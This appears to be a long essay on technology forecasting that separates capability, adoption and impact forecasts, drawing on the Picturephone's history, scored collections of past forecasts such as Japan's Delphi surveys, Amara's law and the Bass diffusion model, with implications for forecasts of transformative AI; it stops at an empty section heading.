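# Forecasting what technology can do, how fast it spreads and what it changes: the historical record and transformative AI

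## Three kinds of technology forecast

Technology forecasting is the practice of predicting what machines and methods people will have, when they will have them, and how widely they will use them. Governments took it up as an organised activity after the Second World War. In 1945 a committee under the engineer Theodore von Kármán surveyed likely developments for the US Army Air Forces, and in the 1950s and 1960s the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, developed formal methods for questioning experts. The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting as predicting whether and when somebody will invent a useful machine, material or method, what it will be like, how well it will perform, and its "rate of diffusion".

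That definition groups several claims under one name, including claims about whether anyone will invent a machine and about its diffusion (its spread through its possible users over time). It leaves out the wider effects of using the machine, although people often ask forecasters about them.

A *capability forecast* is a claim that a technical feat will be possible by a certain date, whether or not anyone uses it. An *adoption forecast* is a claim about how many people or firms will use a technology by a certain date, or how intensively. An *impact forecast* is a claim about what that use will change, such as output, jobs, institutions or habits. One working machine in a laboratory can make a capability forecast true. Checking an adoption forecast requires a count of users, and checking an impact forecast requires a comparison with what would have happened without the technology, which nobody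 can observe directly.

Transformative AI is AI whose effects on society are comparable to those of the agricultural or industrial revolution, though definitions differ on how to measure this. A forecast of when it will arrive is therefore an impact forecast, even when the forecaster reasons mostly from what AI systems can do.

Forecasts about technology often do not make clear whether they are about capability, adoption or impact, so two people can agree on what happened and still disagree about whether a forecast came true. "Computers will diagnose disease" could mean that a program gets as many diagnoses right as doctors do on a set of cases with known answers (capability), that hospitals use such programs on their patients (adoption), or that patients are healthier as a result (impact). A program could match doctors in the test and then sit unused for twenty years because insurers will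 not pay for it or because nobody has settled who is liable for its errors. Hospitals could also buy the program and see little change in patients' health because doctors overrule it whenever it disagrees with them. A hospital short of staff might even use a program that is worse than its doctors because the program is available at night.

It also helps to distinguish four events in a technology's history. Invention is when the technology first works, and first commercial sale is when someone outside the project pays for it. Wide use begins when a stated share of possible users have it, and effects begin when that use changes something else. The *adoption lag* is the time from invention to a stated level of use.

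### The video telephone

The video telephone has passed very slowly through all of these stages, and people made forecasts about it at each one. The idea is nearly as old as the telephone. According to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*, the British magazine *Punch* printed a cartoon of a video telephone in 1878.

Video calling has no single date of invention. On 7 April 1927 Herbert Hoover, then US Secretary of Commerce, spoke from Washington to people in New York who could see him on equipment from Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T. The apparatus took up half a room and showed 18 frames a second, according to BizTech's *AT&T Picturephone Helped Usher in the Video Conference Era* (2017), and the picture travelled only one way. AT&T demonstrated a two-way system in 1930. The German post office opened public video booths in Berlin and Leipzig in 1936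 and closed the service in 1940, during the war. By 1956 Bell Labs could send recognisable pictures over ordinary telephone wires, but only one still image every two seconds.

Commercial service in the United States began on 25 June 1964, when AT&T opened Picturephone booths in New York, Chicago and Washington. A three-minute call cost between $16 and $27, and few people wanted one. AT&T redesigned the equipment and tried it out inside large companies. In 1969 it had 41 sets running in the Pittsburgh and New York offices of Westinghouse, an electrical manufacturer, and Bell Labs' *The Picture of the Future*, a special issue of its house journal that year, described the users' acceptance as enthusiastic. When the paid service opened in Pittsburgh the next year, Westinghouse was the largest customer and leased twelve sets. (The trial had covered New York as well, so the comparison is not quite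 fair.)

The mayor of Pittsburgh made the inaugural call on AT&T's Picturephone service on 30 June 1970. Young (2020), in *CMU Celebrates Picturephone's 50th Anniversary by Recreating Historic First Call*, treats this as the start of commercial video calling, despite the 1964 booths. The service started with 38 sets at eight companies. The first set cost $160 a month, about $1,000 in 2016 money, including thirty minutes of calls. Invention & Technology reports that Pittsburgh had 33 sets a year later, and Engadget puts the number in use by 1973 at about 450. AT&T stopped marketing the service nationally that year, and by July 1974 Pittsburgh had five sets left. BizTech and Historic Pittsburgh's *Mayor Flaherty and the Picturephone* (1970) both rely on AT&T's own archives for the 1970 and 1974 figures, so their agreement is not independent confirmation, but AT&T had little reason to understate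 its own sales.

AT&T tried again in 1992 with a $1,500 videophone that used ordinary telephone lines, and sold roughly 30,000. By the mid-2000s many people owned laptops, and later phones, with built-in cameras, and were already paying for internet connections for other reasons, so they needed only software to make video calls. Skype appeared in August 2003 and Apple's FaceTime in mid-2010, and in 2017 BizTech described video calling as something most people with a smartphone and a modern network did regularly. The camera, the screen and the network were *complements*, things that must exist before a technology is worth using, and AT&T had tried to sell nearly all of them together for one purpose.

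The forecasts of capability were rather good. Harold Osborne, an AT&T engineer, predicted in 1948 that people would carry a watch-like device with buttons on one side and a screen on the other, and see a friend's face on it in colour and in three dimensions. He was right except about the third dimension. The Bell Labs issue of 1969 lists improvements then under study: colour, conference calls that switch automatically to whoever is speaking, and transmission of only those parts of the picture that change from frame to frame. All of these are now ordinary features of video calling.

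The adoption forecasts did much worse, with one modest exception. In 1964 AT&T correctly said that it could not yet hope to serve homes and offices with the Picturephone, partly because one picture needed the bandwidth of 125 voice telephones, according to a report from that July in Scientific American's *First Picturephone Requires an Enormous Pocket*. By 1970, according to Invention & Technology, company officials expected 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and three million by the mid-1980s. Digital Trends gives the forecast for 1975 as 50,000 sets in 25 cities. The actual figure, 450 sets, was less than one per cent of either forecast for 1975.

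Later forecasters repeated the error. *Distance Multimedia* (2008) looks back at a book from a dozen years earlier that expected videoconferencing to become mainstream by the end of the 1990s. Instead, the companies selling it began a sharp decline in 1996. Confident predictions that video would replace the voice call go back to at least 1927, according to Lindbergh's *The Past, Present, and Future of Video Telephony*. The Bell Labs engineers were roughly right that large corporations would adopt the service before households did. Lindbergh describes video conferencing as a successful niche product in business when it still had no mass market.

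The sceptics have a mixed record too. A. Michael Noll, who had worked on business plans and market research at AT&T, argued in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that neither technology nor cost had much to do with the Picturephone's collapse. He thought it added little to a telephone call and that some users found it a drawback. According to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, when he polled his lecture audiences, some people said they would like to see the other person on a call, but very few said they would like to be seen. Invention & Technology, writing after another failed launch in 2000, took the same view, that most people "simply don't want to see or be seen". This was a fair account of the products then on sale, but within about a decade it was wrong as a forecast of what people would do once a video call cost nothing extra.

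AT&T later blamed high costs for Picturephone's failure, with some justification, since one Picturephone call took up the capacity of 300 to 400 voice calls on the long-distance links of 1969. But a subscriber at the Pittsburgh launch also had at most 37 other screens to call. Between 1974 and 2010, the price of a video call fell and the number of people within reach of one rose. Because both changed together, we can't tell from this history how much each mattered.

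Julius Molnar, executive vice president of Bell Labs, made an impact forecast in 1969. He predicted that before the turn of the century the Picturephone would displace the existing means of communication and make many trips unnecessary. He expected this to reduce the need for dense cities, and hoped traffic jams would stop growing. Hardly anyone was making video calls by his deadline, so they could not have had these effects. As late as October 2004, MIT Technology Review's *Can You See Me Now?* described videoconferencing as "once again" seeming close to success.

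The National Research Council's committee held that a forecast is good if it leads to better decisions, whatever its accuracy. By that standard, AT&T had the wrong kind of forecast for the Picturephone. It knew a great deal about whether the device would work, but the success of the roughly half a billion dollars it spent depended on how many people would pay for it.

### Adding up the lags

The date of an impact can be written as a sum:

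$$T_{\text{impact}} = T_{\text{capability}} + L_{\text{adoption}} + L_{\text{effect}}$$

Here $T_{\text{capability}}$ is the date at which the technology first works, $L_{\text{adoption}}$ is the adoption lag, and $L_{\text{effect}}$ is the further time before wide use produces the effect in question. If video calling came into wide use around 2010, the adoption lag is 83 years from Hoover's call in 1927, 54 years from the still pictures of 1956, and 46 years from the booths of 1964. All three starting points are defensible. The adoption lag depends on the thresholds chosen for "works" and "wide use", and different choices can change it by decades.

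Knowing more about what engineers can build can barely improve a forecast of the impact date, which is the sum of the capability date, the adoption lag and the effect lag. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that a forecaster's typical error is 5 years on the capability date, 20 years on the adoption lag and 10 years on the effect lag, and that the three errors are independent. Then the typical error on the impact date is $\sqrt{5^2+20^2+10^2}$, or about 22.9 years. Halving the capability error reduces this only to 22.5 years. In practice the errors are probably not independent, because someone who is too optimistic about a device will tend to put the capability date too early and both lags too short, which makes the total error larger.

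The sum is, however, a misleading description of how technologies develop. It gives a final date only if the technology eventually comes into wide use, and many inventions never do. Strictly speaking, the Picturephone never did, because the video calling that people adopted forty years later was a different product on a different network.

The stages also overlap. Alcoa, the aluminium company whose chairman took the inaugural Picturephone call in 1970, had by 1971 built an information system that displayed company data on its Picturephone screens. The Picturephone had changed how one firm worked when the whole city had only a few dozen sets. Some effects come before wide use, so a single $L_{\text{effect}}$ measured from wide use will miss them.

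Use can also affect capability. Bell Labs changed the Picturephone's equipment and operation in 1965 because of what it had learned from the first public users, and redesigned the set again by 1968 after trials in offices. The machine that went on sale in 1970 was partly a product of this earlier adoption. Where this happens, a forecaster cannot estimate $T_{\text{capability}}$ and $L_{\text{adoption}}$ separately, because a technology that few people use may also improve slowly.

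The last difficulty is that forecasters have to predict an effect's size and direction as well as its date. Molnar thought that video calls would reduce the need for ordinary trips for shopping and business, but would probably strengthen people's urge to travel and see the world for themselves. Because these effects oppose each other, he could have been right about both, and about when they would happen, without knowing whether total travel would rise or fall.

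The video telephone fits a more general claim, that forecasters have judged feasibility fairly well but timing and effects badly. If the claim is true, correctly forecasting what AI systems will be able to do is weak evidence of being right about when AI will become transformative. One case cannot establish the claim, especially one that people retell because its forecasts were so bad. *On the persistence of lackluster demand* (Wymbs and Schnaars, 2004) calls the videophone an extreme example. Collections of old forecasts in which researchers have scored both the hits and the misses are a fairer test.

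## How old forecasts scored

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared predictions that Americans made in that period with what later happened. The predictions covered both changes in technology and the effects of those changes. Fewer than half had come true, or were coming true, when he wrote. The predictions about effects were significantly less accurate than those about technology.

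This is a fairly direct test of the claim that forecasters judge feasibility better than effects, because both kinds of prediction come from the same country, period and study. But it supports only half of the claim. "Significantly less accurate" means that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could still be wide or narrow. The overall success rate of under half doesn't show that the predictions about technology did well, either. If the two kinds were equally common and 45 per cent of all the predictions came true (these numbers are invented), the success rates could have been 50 per cent for technology and 40 per cent for effects, or 75 and 15. It would be fair to say that people who got 75 per cent of the technology predictions right had a reasonable sense of what was feasible, but odd to say so if they got only 50 per cent right.

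Some of the gap may also come from the scoring, since an effect is harder to check than the existence of a machine.

Wise also found that general technical expertise had at best a weak connection with accuracy, and expertise in the particular subject had none. This is evidence against the idea that engineers can tell what is feasible, because people who knew a technology well should then have predicted more accurately. Enthusiasm does not explain the errors, because people who predicted that things would stay the same were not significantly more or less accurate than people who predicted change.

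### The hundred innovations of *The Year 2000*

In 1967 Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist turned futurist, and his colleague Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which lists a hundred technical innovations they called very likely by the end of the century. In *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts from a range of scientific fields independently rate each forecast from 1 ("Bingo", a remarkable prediction that had come true) through 2 ("Okay") and 3 ("Not Yet") to 4 ("Oops") and 5 ("What?", as in what were they thinking). Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower, and about 45 of the hundred met that standard.

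This rule was strict, because one judge could make a forecast fail. If seven judges chose "Okay" and the eighth chose "Not Yet", the average was 17/8, or 2.125, which was too high to pass. The judges also differed greatly about how many forecasts had come true, partly because some were vaguely worded (one was for new techniques for keeping fit). The 45 per cent is therefore approximate and, if anything, a little low.

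Kahn and Wiener were much more confident than this. They wrote that for every item one could find a responsible opinion giving it "a great likelihood", and that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 per cent of these estimates. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, says this may mean that they expected 90 to 95 of the innovations to happen, or only that they thought each of those 90 to 95 had a great likelihood, which could mean a probability between 65 and 90 per cent. Muehlhauser prefers the stronger reading, because the book also lists 25 "less likely" possibilities at even odds, "give or take a factor of five". Odds of five to one in favour are a probability of 83 per cent, so each of the hundred innovations needed a probability above 83 per cent to be more likely than everything on the shorter list.

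The forecasters were overconfident on either reading. Even the weakest version of the milder reading, which gives 90 items a 65 per cent probability and the other ten no chance, implies 58.5 expected successes. Albright's strict rule might explain some of the difference between 58.5 and 45, but hardly the difference between 90 and 45.

The table below sorts the judges' four best-rated and four worst-rated forecasts by the kind of claim each makes. The sorting is rough because several forecasts combine a claim about what is possible with a claim about its price or use.

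| Forecast for 2000 | Rating | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, high-capacity communication, both local and worldwide | Best four | Capability, at a low price |
| Pervasive business use of computers | Best four | Adoption |
| Satellite broadcasts direct to home receivers | Best four | Capability |
| Many applications for lasers and masers | Best four | Capability, with some use |
| Human hibernation for months or years | Worst four | Capability |
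| Nuclear explosives for mining, excavation and power | Worst four | Mostly adoption |
| Cheap and reasonably effective missile defence | Worst four | Capability, at a low price |
| Human hibernation for hours or days | Worst four | Capability |

Forecasts of capability did not consistently score higher than forecasts of adoption or effects. The clearest adoption forecast is among the best four, and human hibernation, which is purely a matter of capability, appears twice among the worst. Nuclear explosives better fit the idea that forecasters are good at predicting feasibility and bad at predicting what follows. The explosives had existed since 1945, but forecasters wrongly predicted that people would dig with them.

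Accuracy varied greatly by field. Albright divided the hundred forecasts into nine fields, including health, defence, aerospace, materials and the environment. About 80 per cent of the forecasts in computing and communications were correct, and no other field had more than about half correct. His explanation is that forecasters in 1967 could already see computing and communications equipment getting steadily better and cheaper, and could extend the trend. Falling costs also let more people experiment, which helped to keep the trend going. This is plausible, but he proposed it after seeing the results. A proper test would pick out the fields with steady trends beforehand and check whether forecasts in those fields were more accurate.

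Kahn and Wiener's list cannot settle whether the effects of technology are harder to predict than the technology itself, because it is a list of technical innovations and few items are about consequences. It is better evidence on feasibility, though a miss may only mean that something arrived late. A forecast that came true in 2005 counts as a miss, even though Kahn and Wiener were right that it could be done. Albright's 45 per cent therefore measures feasibility and timing together, and understates how often they were right about feasibility alone.

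### Japan's surveys

Japan has by far the largest record of this kind. About every five years since 1971, its government has asked experts what science and technology will achieve over the next thirty years. Each topic in the survey is a short description of a future achievement, and the experts estimate the year it will be realised. The survey uses the Delphi method, in which experts answer the same questionnaire in two or more rounds. Before each new round they see a summary of the group's earlier answers, and some of them move towards the majority. The organisers report the median estimate for each topic.

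The five surveys from 1971 to 1992 contain 4,320 topics, counting repeats. In 2009 twelve panels of experts sorted these topics into fully realised, partly realised and not realised. The share that had come about at least in part was around 70 per cent, according to Yokoo (2011), in *Have Past Foresight exercises been able to correctly indicate future directions?*. She takes this as a sign that the surveys are reasonably reliable. (She works at the National Institute of Science and Technology Policy, or NISTEP, which has run them since the 1992 survey.)

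The scores depend heavily on the meaning of "partly realised". The panels used this label when some of what a topic described had happened, or when the topic had come true on one interpretation but not another. By 2009, for example, they counted space tourism around the earth as partly realised. The Institute for Future Engineering (未来工学研究所)'s *Study about the realization rate of the Delphi survey* gives the results for each survey about twenty years after it took place and shows how the topics changed. The figures are percentages of each survey's topics.

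| Survey | Year assessed | Fully realised | Partly realised | Not realised | Topics about widespread use | Topics with short-term forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 1989 | 28 | 36 | 36 | 19 | 24 |
| 1977 | 1994 | 21 | 63 | 16 | 25 | 32 |
| 1982 | 1999 | 20 | 51 | 29 | 31 | 27 |
| 1987 | 2004 | 16 | 55 | 29 | 26 | 13 |
| 1992 | 2009 | 10 | 58 | 32 | 27 | 2 |

After two decades, between 72 and 90 per cent of the forecasts had not been fully realised, but in most of the surveys about 30 per cent had not been realised even in part. Whether the surveys look like a success or a failure therefore depends on how one counts the partly realised forecasts.

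The organisers changed the mix of questions over the period when full realisation fell from 28 to 10 per cent, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the experts became less skilled. The Institute for Future Engineering points out that from 1982 the surveys had more topics about explaining phenomena and about widespread use. Widespread use depends on social conditions, which makes topics about it hard to assess, and the panels often marked them as partly realised. This suggests that forecasts of adoption are more often only partly realised than forecasts of development are.

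The larger share of widespread-use topics can explain only a little of the fall, however. Even if no widespread-use topic ever came fully true, and all other topics did so at the same rate in every survey, the growth in widespread-use topics from 19 to 27 per cent would have lowered the fully realised share only from 28 to 25 per cent. The actual share fell to 10 per cent. The change in time horizon was much bigger. About a quarter of the topics in 1971 had short-term forecasts, and almost none did in 1992. Topics that experts expected to come true soon have generally done better, so part of the decline probably reflects harder questions.

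The differences between fields partly match those Albright found. A high share of forecasts about information and communications technology were fully realised, while those about transport and energy did badly however realisation was counted. But forecasts about health, medicine, safety and the environment also scored well once the panels counted partial realisation, better than they did in Albright's study.

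### Why the Japanese forecasts failed

The panels also recorded why each unrealised topic had failed, and they blamed technical problems most often. In health and medicine these explained more than 75 per cent of the failures. In energy, transport and construction, cost was a major obstacle as well. Social problems and weak demand mattered more in the surveys of 1971 and 1977, which had more social topics. In communications, about 30 per cent of the failures in the 1987 and 1992 surveys came about because another technology had taken over the job, according to Yokoo's Japanese original of 2010, *過去の予測調査に挙げられた科学技術は実現したのか*. (The English version applies that figure to all fields, apparently through a slip in translation.)

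Experts in the 1992 survey seem to have misjudged technical feasibility more often than obstacles such as cost, law or lack of interest. Yokoo lists thirteen important topics that they had expected to be realised by 2009 but that had not been. Seven failed for technical reasons alone, including an HIV vaccine, expected in 2003, and the extensive industrial use of room-temperature superconductors, expected in 2008. Only two failed for purely social reasons, one of them the disposal of high-level nuclear waste.

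The list is not a fair sample of all failures, though, and the survey questions were mainly about technology, so there were more chances for technical failure. The clearest impact forecast among the thirteen was that early detection and better public knowledge would raise average five-year survival for all cancers from 50 to over 70 per cent by 2003. The panel attributed its failure to technical difficulty, social problems and cost. This mix of reasons is unsurprising, since a problem at any stage can make an impact forecast fail.

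Some forecasts were right about a use but wrong about the equipment. In 1971 the experts expected a worldwide booking network for transport and large hotels by 1980, and direct access to overseas databanks by 1987. Later surveys added exchanges for second-hand goods and electronic libraries of books, pictures and films. People now do all of these things over the internet, which none of these forecasts mentioned. In 1992 the experts expected ISDN, a digital telephone service, to cover almost every country by 2004, but another technology replaced it. With the Picturephone, AT&T was right about the equipment but wrong about the use.

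### Timing

The evaluators did not compare the predicted years with the actual ones, because it is often hard to say what year a topic came true. This is a serious gap, because without that comparison the surveys can't be used to test whether forecasts have a poor record on timing, which is part of the claim.

There is some evidence that forecasts can be too late as well as too early. When each survey was assessed about twenty years later, 20 to 30 per cent of the topics that experts had expected after the assessment date had already been at least partly realised. Early arrivals were especially common in the life sciences. Experts in 1992 had expected 46 topics in that field to be realised in 2010 or later, but panels judged that 29 of them had been at least partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, where experts had also expected long waits, only one or two topics arrived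 early.

These figures need some caution because they also count topics that were only partly realised. Yokoo names thirteen topics from the 1992 survey that came about more than five years early, and the panels had marked all of them as only partly realised. These topics include brain–computer interfaces, gene therapy for many inherited diseases and an explanation of how individuals age. Yokoo gives no corresponding rate for topics that experts had expected to come about before the assessment but that had not, so her figures don't show whether the experts' forecasts were too early or too late on average.

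The predicted years are also less precise than they look. In 1971 the experts gave 2000 as the year for cloning laboratory animals from somatic cells (ordinary body cells). Scientists announced the birth of Dolly the sheep in February 1997, so the forecast was only a little late. But the experts in the 1997 survey, who answered just before that announcement, gave a median of 2015 for the practical use of such cloning in livestock. Yokoo concludes that the year 2000 in the 1971 survey meant little more than that about half the experts thought cloning possible in the long run. She also criticizes the Delphi method more generally, because a median hides the few people who see a breakthrough coming.

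The opposite error could last for decades. In 1977 the experts expected practical techniques to prevent cancer from spreading through the body by 1993. Later surveys asked the question in two fields and got two answers. In 1982 the experts expected effective measures by 1999 or 2003, in 1987 by 2002 or 2005, and in 1992 by 2007 or 2011. Each forecast was roughly fifteen to twenty years ahead. A forecast year that keeps moving like this seems to show how hard the experts think the problem is, and it is of little use for predicting when the problem will be solved.

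### Separate dates for a technology and its use

Later surveys asked about capability and adoption separately. The ninth covered 832 topics and drew answers from 2,900 experts, who each gave one date for technological realisation and another for social realisation. NISTEP's *The 9th Science and Technology Foresight* (2010) defines technological realisation as the necessary technical conditions being in place somewhere in the world, and social realisation as availability in Japan as actual goods and services.

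The experts expected drugs that prevent the spread of cancer to be technically ready by 2023 and in general clinical use by 2032, a gap of nine years. They expected cheap, large thin-film solar cells with an efficiency of at least 20 per cent by 2019 and their general use by 2027, a gap of eight years. Each gap includes both the time to turn the technology into a product and the time for it to reach Japan. Both gaps are much shorter than the 46 to 83 years that video calling took, but they are forecasts, so they show what the experts believed about diffusion and not how long it took. Two topics out of 832 are also too few to show what was typical.

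The experts seem to have been less settled in their views about when technologies would come into use. In *The 10th Science and Technology Foresight*, Yokoo and Koshiba (2016) examined how answers to the tenth survey changed when respondents saw the results of the previous round. The median year moved in about a fifth of the topics, usually to two or three years later. The range of answers narrowed in about half, to around five years. These changes were especially common for dates of social implementation and for dates far in the future. The narrower range is not evidence of greater accuracy, because a group can agree closely on a wrong date.

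If feasibility really is easier to forecast than use, topics about developing a technology should have a clearly higher realisation rate than topics about its widespread use with similar predicted dates. Researchers could test this directly, because the wording of each topic shows whether it is about explaining something, developing it, putting it to practical use or seeing it spread. The Institute for Future Engineering's more recent *Survey on the status of realization of future science and technology* (2022) kept that classification. It covered 1,596 topics, drawn from the surveys of 1997 and 2001 and from those 1992 topics that earlier panels had marked as unrealised. The researchers looked for evidence such as press releases and news reports, then asked experts about the doubtful cases. About 70 per cent of the topics had come about fully or in part, but the survey gives only this one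 rate for all the stages together.

### Amara's law

A popular saying, which people usually credit to Roy Amara, a former head of the Institute for the Future in California, is that we overestimate the effect of a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. Write $F(t)$ for the effect that people forecast $t$ years ahead, and $A(t)$ for the effect that actually occurs. The law then states that there is some time $t^*$ such that

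$$F(t) > A(t) \text{ for } t < t^*, \qquad F(t) < A(t) \text{ for } t > t^*.$$

A straight-line forecast of something that starts slowly and then speeds up can produce this result. But the law gives no value for $t^*$, so if a forecast turns out too high after thirty years, a believer can always say that thirty years is still the short run.

The old forecasts only partly support the idea that forecasters underestimate the long run. Some advances in the life sciences arrived earlier than forecast, so those forecasts seem to have been underestimates. But more than half of the innovations that Kahn and Wiener forecast 33 years ahead failed to appear. The experts who kept pushing back their forecast date for a way to stop cancer from spreading were too optimistic from the 1970s to at least the 1990s. At Bell Labs in 1969, Molnar looked about thirty years ahead and greatly overestimated how much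 the Picturephone would change travel and cities. On this evidence, raising all long-run estimates would have made many of them worse.

However, these lists are a poor place to look for long-run underestimates, because a technology that experts left out of a survey never counts against them, even if it later succeeds. Kishimoto and Tomizawa (2025), in *生成AIや人工知能に関するデルファイ調査検索による科学技術予測の推移*, found that none of the 832 topics in the ninth survey mentioned artificial intelligence, compared with 44 topics in the twelfth. Amara's law is also about the size of effects, whereas Albright's judges and the Japanese panels mostly scored whether a thing existed or was in use. So the collections are evidence against treating the law as a dependable rule, but they cannot show that it is false.

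### Which half of the claim holds up

A hit rate alone cannot show that forecasters judged feasibility well, because it depends on how bold they were. Anyone can score close to 100 per cent by listing only what engineers have nearly finished. Japan's 70 per cent and Albright's 45 per cent therefore don't show that the Japanese experts were better. A fair comparison would need other people's estimates for the same items, and Muehlhauser points out that nobody has such estimates from 1967 for Kahn and Wiener's list. But Kahn and Wiener did state their confidence, and their hit rate fell far short of it on a list that was mostly claims about what would be possible.

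The claim that effects are harder to forecast has firmer support, because it needs only a comparison between two kinds of prediction, and Wise made that comparison within one collection. However, the claim relies heavily on his study. The Japanese panels' trouble with topics about widespread use also supports it, although that trouble may partly reflect how the forecasts were scored. The later collections also contain few forecasts about social effects. Ithiel de Sola Pool's study of predictions about the telephone has many more, but it covers only one technology.

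The evidence that experts knew what could be built is strongest for computing and communications, where both Albright's judges and the Japanese panels found a high success rate. It is weak for technology in general. Many forecasts failed because nobody could make the technology work by the predicted date, so these records don't justify assuming that the date a technology will work is the reliable part of a forecast of its impact.

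## How technologies spread and why the timing is hard to predict

The share of people who have adopted a successful technology usually follows an S-shaped curve. It rises slowly at first, then quickly, and then slowly again as it approaches a ceiling. The economist Zvi Griliches fitted curves of this shape in 1957 to the spread of hybrid corn among farmers in the American Midwest. Edwin Mansfield did much the same in 1961 for twelve innovations in coal, steel, brewing and railways, as Fink, Menéndez and Raffo recount in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (2026). The usual formula is the logistic curve,

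$$Y(t)=\frac{\delta_1}{1+e^{-(\delta_2+\delta_3 t)}}$$

where $\delta_1$ is the ceiling, $\delta_3$ sets the speed and $\delta_2$ places the curve on the calendar. Anyone who knew these three numbers at the start would know when the technology would come into wide use. The trouble is that forecasters have to estimate them from the early part of the curve.

An S-curve doesn't show why people adopted a technology. In "epidemic" explanations, people learn about it from those who already have it, so each adoption leads to more until few people are left to persuade. Other explanations don't require this contact. If firms differ in how much they would gain from a machine, and its price falls steadily, the few that gain most buy first, the many in the middle buy next at about the same time as each other, and the few that gain least buy last. Two forecasters could therefore fit the same curve but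 disagree about what would speed up adoption.

### The Bass model

Frank Bass, a professor of marketing, described imitation with a simple equation in *A New Product Growth for Model Consumer Durables* (1969). He tested it on past sales of eleven household goods, and the equation predicted the size and date of their sales peaks well.

Let $F(t)$ be the share of eventual adopters who have already adopted by time $t$. In the Bass model, those who have not yet adopted do so at a rate of $p+qF$ per year. The coefficient $p$ is the rate at which people adopt regardless of what others do, and $q$ measures how strongly they imitate. If $p=0.03$ and $q=0.38$, people without the product adopt at a rate of 3 per cent a year at launch, and 22 per cent a year once half the market has it. Since only the remaining share, $1-F$, can still adopt,

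$$\frac{dF}{dt}=(p+qF)(1-F).$$

Dividing both sides by the right-hand side and integrating from $F(0)=0$ gives

$$\frac{p+qF}{p(1-F)}=e^{(p+q)t}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad F(t)=\frac{1-e^{-(p+q)t}}{1+\frac{q}{p}e^{-(p+q)t}}.$$

At half adoption $F=\tfrac12$, and the left side of the first equation becomes $2+q/p$. The time to half adoption is therefore

$$t_{1/2}=\frac{\ln(2+q/p)}{p+q}.$$

For a product with $q=0.38$ and $p=0.03$, this is $2.686/0.41$, or about 6.6 years. For a second product with the same $q$ but $p=0.003$, it is $4.857/0.383$, or about 12.7 years. Imitation is equally strong in both cases, but the second product takes much longer to gain enough users for others to imitate. After five years, the first product has reached 33 per cent of its market and the second 4 per cent.

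Yearly sales rise to a peak and then fall if $q$ is larger than $p$. If $p$ is larger, sales are highest at launch. *The Bass Model*, a marketing text, gives blockbuster films as an example. But $F$ can only rise towards 1, so the equation cannot describe a product that people abandon, such as the Picturephone.

### What early sales can reveal

A forecaster who knew the size of the market could soon tell the two cases apart, because one product starts by selling to 3 per cent of its market a year and the other to 0.3 per cent. For a new technology, though, the size of the market is usually one of the things to be forecast. Write $M$ for the number of eventual adopters and $N$ for the number so far. Yearly sales are then

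$$n=pM+(q-p)N-\frac{q}{M}N^2.$$

While $N$ is small, the last term hardly matters, and sales follow the straight line $pM+(q-p)N$. A forecaster can learn only two numbers from a straight line, $pM$ and $q-p$, but the model has three unknowns, $p$, $q$ and $M$. Only the last term distinguishes a small market of eager buyers from a large market of reluctant ones. For the product with $p=0.03$, this term lowers sales by about 6 per cent when a tenth of the market has adopted, and ordinary year-to-year variation in sales could easily hide that.

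The table shows three made-up products. A and B have the values of $p$ and $q$ used above, but B's market is ten times as large. C's market is the same size as B's, but its $p$ and $q$ are chosen so that its early sales resemble A's.

| | Product A | Product B | Product C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eventual adopters | 1 million | 10 million | 10 million |
| $p$ | 0.03 | 0.003 | 0.0032 |
| $q$ | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.2832 |
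| New adopters in year 1 (thousands) | 36 | 36 | 37 |
| Year 2 | 49 | 53 | 49 |
| Year 3 | 65 | 77 | 64 |
| Year 4 | 83 | 110 | 84 |
| Year 5 | 98 | 157 | 110 |
| Year 6 | 108 | 222 | 143 |
| Years to half adoption | 6.6 | 12.7 | 15.7 |

Sales of A and B are almost the same in the first year and clearly different by the fourth. Sales of A and C stay within about 3 per cent of each other for four years, by which time A has reached 23 per cent of its market and C has reached 2 per cent. An analyst with four years of slightly noisy sales data could not tell whether the product was A or C, although A will reach half its market nine years before C. The difference in sales becomes obvious only in years five and six, when A's sales are close to their peak.

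Van den Bulte and Lilien (1997), in *Bias and Systematic Change in the Parameter Estimates of Macro-Level Diffusion Models*, found a related problem in real data. They fitted the Bass model to twelve innovations and recorded how the estimates changed as they added later years. On average, when the number of adopters in the data rose by 10 per cent, the estimated market size rose by about 5 per cent, the estimate of $q$ fell by 10 per cent and that of $p$ rose by 15 per cent. In such studies, the estimated market size is often close to the number of people who have adopted by the last year of data, so the market tends to look nearly full whichever year the data end.

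Estimates can drift like this even when the Bass model is right. When Van den Bulte and Lilien simulated sales from a Bass model and added noise, the estimates drifted by about the same amounts. With data like those in marketing studies, the estimates of market size and $p$ could be 20 per cent too low and the estimate of $q$ 30 per cent too high. For product A, errors of that size would shorten the forecast time to half adoption only from 6.6 years to 6.0, though the forecast market would be a fifth too small. But these biases are averages, and estimates from one short series of sales can be much further off, as A and C show.

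Researchers have made the Bass model more realistic by adding prices, successive generations of a product and random variation, extensions surveyed in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* (2026). But each addition can also add unknowns. When Van den Bulte and Lilien tried more flexible models on six innovations, the estimates drifted more. Forecasters also can't simply correct for the usual drift, because its direction depends on whether the curve is skewed to the left or to the right, according to a 2002 follow-up, *The Impact of Heterogeneity and Ill-Conditioning on Diffusion Model Parameter Estimates*.

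It is also unclear which curve to fit. In *Technological forecasting*, Meade and Islam (1998) counted 29 models that other researchers had proposed and sorted them by when growth is fastest. Two such curves can match closely on past sales and still have different ceilings. Meade and Islam later reviewed 25 years of this research in *Modelling and forecasting the diffusion of innovation* (2006).

Forecasters can instead take $p$ and $q$ from an earlier product, but the forecast's accuracy then depends on whether the new product spreads in a similar way. In 1970 the telephone would have seemed an excellent comparison for the Picturephone, which failed commercially.

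### How long countries have taken

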